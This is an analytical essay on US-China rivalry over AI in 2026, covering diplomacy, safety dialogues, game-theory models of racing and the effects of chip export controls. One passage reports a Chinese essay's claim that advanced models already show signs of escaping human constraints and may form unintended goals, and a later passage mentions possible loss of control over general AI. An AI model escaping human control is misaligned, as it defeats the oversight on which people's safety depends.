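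In June 2026, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about Western claims that AI had become a Chinese-American struggle for supremacy. According to the Beijing News report *全球人工智能竞赛进入"中美争霸"？外交部回应* (2026), she answered that AI was not reserved for great powers and should not slide into confrontation. She said the Initiative and the proposed organisation were both meant to build consensus through dialogue. The report does not quote her using "Cold War mentality" or "zero-sum game", although the question gave her an easy opening to condemn Cold War thinking.

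Xi was also restrained when he opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. Neither phrase appears in the four recommendations at the centre of his speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). The first was for "openness and win-win", but he left out the accusation that usually accompanies such language. He criticised Washington, without naming it, under the heading of safety, where he said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others".

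The first part of that sentence is the familiar, limited complaint that some controls go too far. The second part is harder to apply, because a large part of any government's job is to put its own country's security first. Xi presumably meant that a state should not make itself safer by making others less safe. But he gave no test for distinguishing such conduct from ordinary defence, and China would need one as much as the United States would.

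Xi was more specific about aid. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings. That is 1,000 training places a year, or about eight for each of roughly 130 developing countries, so the training will not close the gap in AI skills by itself. MAZU is probably a better example of a positive-sum project, since an accurate storm warning in one country takes nothing from another.

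### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi announced in the same speech that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been founded in Shanghai. He presented it as China's response to the "Global South", or developing countries, and said its purpose was to promote both the development and the governance of AI. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has long advised the Chinese government on AI, writes in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) that it had 29 founding members and that eight more countries had joined by early October. Kazakhstan was the only member known in August to also belong to Pax Silica, so close US allies such as Japan and Britain seem to have stayed out.

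The organisation's day-to-day work was still fairly undecided in October, when Xue suggested two places to start. The first was mutual recognition of safety tests. He wrote that each country currently has its own methods, and nobody can properly compare the results when two countries test the same model. The second was large-scale training in using open-source models, building on the worldwide popularity of Chinese ones.

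The second idea would help poorer countries and also spread Chinese technology. Xue accused American companies of investing in the Global South to lock countries into their systems, and a training programme built on Chinese models could have a similar effect. Countries would be less dependent, however, because a country that has downloaded an open model can keep running it without the supplier's permission.

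The organisation is also slightly at odds with the Initiative. In 2023 China supported discussing an AI institution within the UN framework, but three years later it had launched one outside the UN, which critics see as the start of China's own bloc. Xue thinks the new organisation could help fill a gap between the existing forums. In his view, the UN has legitimacy but lacks the resources to carry out plans, and its strict procedures may be too slow for AI, while international summits set agendas but can't bind anyone.

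In Xue's division of labour, the UN would concentrate on capacity-building, while standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical matters such as testing. The great powers and small groups of countries would take the most sensitive questions. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a general objection to "small circles". If small groups can be useful, as they are in Xue's view, the objection has to be about whom they leave out and why.

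### What the UN has so far

UN-centred dialogue on AI safety takes place mainly through two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, brings governments together with companies, researchers and others. Neither body can inspect AI models or give orders to companies.

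The United States has opposed both on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

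Kratsios exaggerates what the two bodies can do. His remark is more reasonable as a warning about where they might lead, because in 2023 China wanted to discuss an institution "to govern AI". Washington can also point out that a body working by consensus would let any member, including China, block rules it disliked.

Beijing's supporters admit that the UN is struggling. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). It describes the UN framework as the most authoritative and representative, but says that "multiple complex factors" make it hard for the UN to coordinate the other frameworks. It adds that agreeing on a single technical standard often takes years.

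Qing Yuan wrote that advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that they could develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, and that this might even threaten human survival. Huang had found safety language in the Initiative three years earlier, but nothing in that text was this alarming.

Qing Yuan blamed "certain countries" for part of the failure to respond, saying they had stretched the idea of national security, repeatedly imposed export controls, and bypassed the UN to build club-like "small circles". The essay says this has lowered trust between the great powers and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. It uses neither "Cold War mentality" nor "zero-sum game", but comes close when it urges countries to discard (摒弃) the 博弈思维, roughly "game mentality", of using AI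 as a tool and a weapon. That expression combines the second half of "zero-sum game" with the second half of "Cold War mentality".

The essay proposes starting with less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. But if models are already slipping out of human control, these projects won't address the danger, and the trust they create may come too late. Xue instead expected the first priority in talks with Washington to be a system for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, which he considered technical enough to avoid most of the politics.

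### Talking to Washington directly

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a governmental dialogue on AI. The two governments had had little contact on AI before then. According to Chinese state television's *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), officials held one session on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

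China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led a "first dialogue" on AI during their trade talks in New York, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The dialogue was the first in a new series, separate from the Geneva session two years earlier. The arrangement made senior officials with direct access to their leaders responsible for AI safety, but it also tied the issue to tariff negotiations.

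During Xi's state visit that week, the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one uses "in November". Each describes the incident channel in one sentence, without defining an incident or setting a deadline for reporting one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that officials had discussed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit took place.

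It is unclear whether the channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood it was already running. Bessent, who is in a position to know, said on 10 November only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The state television report compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is a good one, though odd from a country that criticizes Cold War thinking. The hotline worked because two hostile governments both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and neither had to trust the other or give up competing. An AI channel could work the same way.

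Whether the promised November round took place is also uncertain. Bessent had said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump named superintelligence as one area for more cooperation. Xinhua did not mention a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. The two governments may have counted the summit as the round, held a separate round without publicity, or delayed it.

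The day after the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over nuclear weapons and otherwise called for prudence in developing military AI. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general line about human control but no military agreement. It is a short summary, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong, but so far only the American side has reported the specific commitment.

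In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He added that this competition would not affect the military agreement.

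## Is the criticism right?

Treasury Secretary Bessent believes the United States can keep its lead in AI and still make safety agreements with China. If Beijing's criticism is right, this is much harder than he thinks. The criticism combines four claims that need different evidence: that AI rivalry is not zero-sum, that US policy treats it as if it were, that the controls fail, and that they damage cooperation on safety.

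### Is AI rivalry zero-sum?

Since the 1980s political scientists have argued about whether states can safely consider only their own gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view, arguing that liberal scholars had misunderstood why "anarchy", the absence of any authority above states, makes governments unwilling to cooperate. Realists think a state has to ask who will gain more from a deal, because its partner may later use those gains against it.

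Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

| | US payoff | China payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate on AI | 6 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

Both countries do better by cooperating, which gives China 4 and the United States 6, than by racing, which gives them 1 and 2. If each state subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own, where k measures how much it minds the rival's success, China values cooperation at 4 − 6k and racing at 1 − 2k. It then prefers cooperation only if k is below 0.75. At k = 1, cooperation is worth 2 to the United States and −2 to China, while racing is worth 1 and −1. Each pair adds up to zero, so the game has become zero-sum without any change in the technology.

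So Chinese officials are right that an attitude can spoil a deal that would benefit both sides. In this example, though, China refuses the deal. The United States gains more from cooperation and would accept it even at k = 1. A weaker state has at least as much reason as a stronger one to worry about relative gains.

A high k may also have little to do with mentality. A government has good reason to mind a rival's gains if the rival could turn them into weapons, and much less reason if war between them is unthinkable. If circumstances set k, urging Washington to change how it thinks won't lower it.

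Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more than two, because a state that turns down a good deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. Only two countries build the most advanced AI models on a large scale, which makes AI an unusually hard case for "win-win cooperation".

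The danger of accidents changes the calculation. Suppose racing carries a probability p of an accident that costs each side 10. At k = 0.8, China values cooperation at −0.8 and racing at −0.6 − 2p, so it prefers cooperation once p exceeds 0.1. The United States prefers it already. The risk needed to change China's mind rises quickly with k:

| k | Accident risk above which China prefers cooperation |
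|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Prefers it without any risk |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.85 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 1 | No risk is high enough |

At k = 1 the shared loss cancels out, because each side's loss of 10 offsets the other's. A government that thought this way would not care whether a disaster destroyed both countries, and probably no government does think this way. For any k below 1, a large enough catastrophe outweighs the rivalry. If each side lost 100 in the accident instead of 10, the threshold at k = 0.9 would fall from 60 per cent to 6.

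Catastrophic risk is therefore the best argument that AI rivalry is not zero-sum, better than general talk of shared benefits. But it persuades only governments that believe in the risk and think racing makes it worse. Even then, each government may fear that the other will cheat.

More elaborate models give similar results. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If it is less bad, they may race, especially when they are nearly level, or they may both want a pause but not trust each other to keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two competing firms and thought their results might also apply to the United States and China.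 They found that a low risk of disaster leads to racing and a high risk leads to restraint. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, depending on what each side expects of the other.

All this assumes that winning is worth a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, might not gain a decisive advantage over the others. If they are right, racing has smaller benefits as well as greater risks.

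### Does Washington treat it as zero-sum?

American politicians often talk about AI as a zero-sum game. The Trump administration called its AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the president's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests there can be only one winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The paper also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". It argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke it into doing so.

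A businessman's essay and an advisory recommendation are not government policy, and even a president's slogan has to be compared with what his government does. His government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 and took 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A government that counted every Chinese gain as an equal American loss would have made that deal only if it thought the United States would gain more than China. It may well have thought so, since the reported aim of the earlier H20 sales was to keep Chinese customers dependent. But it also opened a dialogue on AI safety and agreed to a channel for reporting incidents.

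In the example's terms, Washington behaves as if k were well above zero and below one. It wants to stay ahead, but it accepts some Chinese gains when it also benefits. The draft letter telling partners to choose between Pax Silica and China's organisation comes closest to zero-sum thinking, but nobody outside the government knows whether the State Department sent it.

Some critics in the West think private interests sustain the rivalry. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications on this narrative, along with major policy papers. Some of the critics it covers argue that technology companies and defence contractors promote the narrative to avoid regulation, while others think it exaggerates China's abilities. The second group's evidence is weaker now. One count they cite gave the United States 61 notable AI models and China 15, but Chinese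 companies have since come much closer.

He and Heeks also suggest that Beijing's own complaints about a "cold war mentality" have probably made the narrative more popular. That seems plausible, since each complaint leads to more headlines that mention AI and the Cold War together.

### Do the controls fail?

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi has said that barriers cannot stop China's progress. In March 2026 he added that a country pushing technological decoupling was "using kindling to put out a fire" and would only burn itself, according to his ministry (*Wang Yi*, 2026).

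The performance of Chinese models supports him up to a point. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best closed models on a common index of test scores. On 3 December 2026 the leading downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American model had reached the same score 93 days before that date, and 64 days before Kimi's release in November. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind when it came out. Four years after the first controls, Chinese companies are still within a few months of the best public American models.

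The gap is wider in some areas, including cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the top downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Cybersecurity is arguably the more relevant measure, because Washington justifies its controls mainly on military grounds. American companies may also have stronger models that they have not released.

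There is also a large gap in hardware. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The controls probably explain only part of the gap, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

Wang Yi's claim that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough" leaves out that Chinese companies have kept up partly by getting round the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, enough for several very large data centres, ended up in China. Other companies rented chips abroad. The investor Stephen Wu explained in the China Money Network report that the American rules limited "where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Reuters reviewed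 more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Washington is now trying to stop Chinese AI companies from using chips abroad and distilling American models, and early signs suggest that this hurts them. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects each one to take at least a year if it can no longer use chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. The black-market price of a rack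 of Nvidia's B300 chips has surged to $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

A longer interval between releases would leave Moonshot further behind before each new model, even if each one came just as close to the American lead as the last. If Moonshot is two months behind when it releases a model and the next comes six months later, it will be eight months behind just before that release. With yearly releases, it would be fourteen months behind.

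These are forecasts from anonymous insiders, and Chinese companies may find ways to adapt. In late November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The Business Times reports that the company claims a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, scarcity has pushed Z.ai towards efficiency, as Wang Yi would predict.

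Chinese officials can say both that the controls cannot stop China and that they do serious harm, if they mean that the controls cause delay and expense but won't stop China in the end. The Moonshot report fits this reading. But the officials can't also say that the controls are useless, because delay is much of what Washington wants. American officials have a similar problem, since they say that the controls protect the US lead and also that Chinese models are dangerously close. They can answer that China would be even closer without the controls, which may be true, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been.

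The evidence for Wang's other claim, that the controls hurt America, is weaker. Nvidia has lost sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that the controls encourage Chinese competitors. When Washington threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies in July 2026, nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to the government to object, according to a Chinese commentary by Li Yan (2026), *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* ("In the new age of intelligence, why cling to old game thinking?"). These examples show harm to particular companies, but not that the country as a whole has lost more than it gained.

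### Do the controls make AI less safe?

Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. Li accuses Washington of zero-sum thinking and Cold War logic, but also makes a more substantial argument about risk in the same commentary.

Li writes that AI is at an early stage and nobody knows which technical route it will take. Models gain abilities that their developers cannot fully explain, and they improve within months or even weeks, so no single country can predict, regulate or control the technology alone. Deepfakes, automated attacks, errors by autonomous systems and a possible loss of control over general AI all cross borders. A high fence can "only partially delay" the spread of the technology, and rival sets of rules leave gaps between them.

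Most of this is persuasive, but it does not mean the United States must end its chip controls. Two governments can agree on a shared danger while one withholds technology from the other. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Those restrictions were in place in 1972, when Washington and Moscow signed agreements limiting nuclear missiles and the defences against them.

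Recent events suggest the same about AI. Xi still met Trump three days after Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips, and they discussed AI safety. The rule may have made China less willing to share information, but it did not end the talks.

Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation under chip restrictions would look like. Some of it would change little, because neither country needs the other's chips to report an accident or compare testing methods. A joint slowdown would be much harder. If both countries stopped where they are, China would be agreeing to stay behind, and it would reasonably want something in return, quite possibly chips. A slowdown under the present controls would also leave the US with a chokepoint over China, and Lee said in the Associated Press report carried by ABC News that each side wants "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

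The opposing view is that an American lead makes safety easier. Amodei, for example, wants both chip restrictions and a joint slowdown. A country that is well ahead can slow down to take precautions and still keep some of its lead, whereas closely matched rivals are each afraid to pause. Roussel and colleagues found some support for this in their model, where the leader pauses more readily than the follower and racing is most likely when the two are nearly level.

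They also found that if the leader pauses, a follower that does not fear catastrophe enough sees a chance to overtake and races on. A lead makes the leader more cautious, but not the follower. A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses it for that, and Trump has played down calls for a slowdown. Even then, a lead of a few months gives little time for caution.

Openness may matter more than the size of the lead. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when each side can hide its latest progress, because a side that cheats can build a larger advantage before the other responds. This supports Li's case for cooperation, but both China and the United States would have to disclose what their best models can do.

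### Does China meet its own standard?

In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. On 9 October its Commerce Ministry announced much wider rules. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the goods' value. The ministry would also review case by case any exports for making chips of 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses.

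The 14-nanometre threshold in China's October rules is close to the one Washington set in 2022. The rules also covered goods made abroad, which Chinese officials call "long-arm jurisdiction" when the United States does it. The ministry replied that its rules were not a ban, that it would approve qualifying civilian applications, and that Washington had escalated first by expanding its trade blacklist. Retaliation is a fair defence, and Beijing suspended the rules within weeks under a truce with Trump. But American officials also describe their rules as licensing requirements aimed at military risks, so if this explanation clears China of a zero-sum mentality, it partly clears the United States too.

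China is wary of dependence too. Washington now allows some sales of H200 chips, but China Money Network reports that Beijing is hesitant to buy them while its own chip industry is growing. Its hesitation may be sensible, but it means giving up a mutual gain to be less vulnerable to a rival, which is the realist reasoning that Chinese diplomats condemn.

Chinese leaders also use competitive language at home. The government's July 2017 AI plan aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" and make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for China to "seize the commanding heights" (抢占制高点) of science and technology. Chinese military lawmakers and experts quoted by He and Heeks describe military AI as "a vantage point in high-end warfare".

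China's best reply is the distinction its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, drew between racing and wrestling. A country can try to be first without tripping anyone else. The distinction is good, but it also makes *Winning the Race* an acceptable slogan. Beijing's case must therefore rest on what the United States does to China, and the chip controls are much better evidence of that than any speech.

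Critics also call the World AI Cooperation Organization a Chinese bloc. Beijing replies that the organization is open to all countries and gives the developing world a voice. On the evidence so far, the reply is fairly strong. Kazakhstan could join both groups, and China has not publicly told members to leave American ones, whereas the State Department's draft letter would have told US partners to stay out of competing initiatives. But the organization could still act as a bloc without a rule against outsiders, because members that come to rely on Chinese models, training and standards may find it hard to disagree with Beijing.

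### Countries that would rather not choose

Many governments accept neither side's version of the rivalry. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in Melbourne on 4 March 2024 that if others had problems with China, "they should not impose it upon us". He was speaking about China in general, not about AI. Malaysia has a lot to lose from a split between the US and China, because it hosts data centres full of American chips and has rented computing power to Chinese customers.

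Countries have found it difficult to avoid choosing between the US and China. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin, which helped Washington enforce its controls. The Business Times reported that, after the new American rule of November 2026, data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Malaysia was also preparing to warn its data centres about companies on US blacklists.

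Beijing's criticism is persuasive partly because of these countries, which did not start the rivalry but now face American rules that affect whom they can do business with. But their position fits poorly with China's account of a developing world held back by Washington. Malaysia wants American chips as well as Chinese customers, and Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese AI groups. For governments like these, the practical objection is to having to choose between the United States and China, and it would apply equally to Beijing if it made the same demand.
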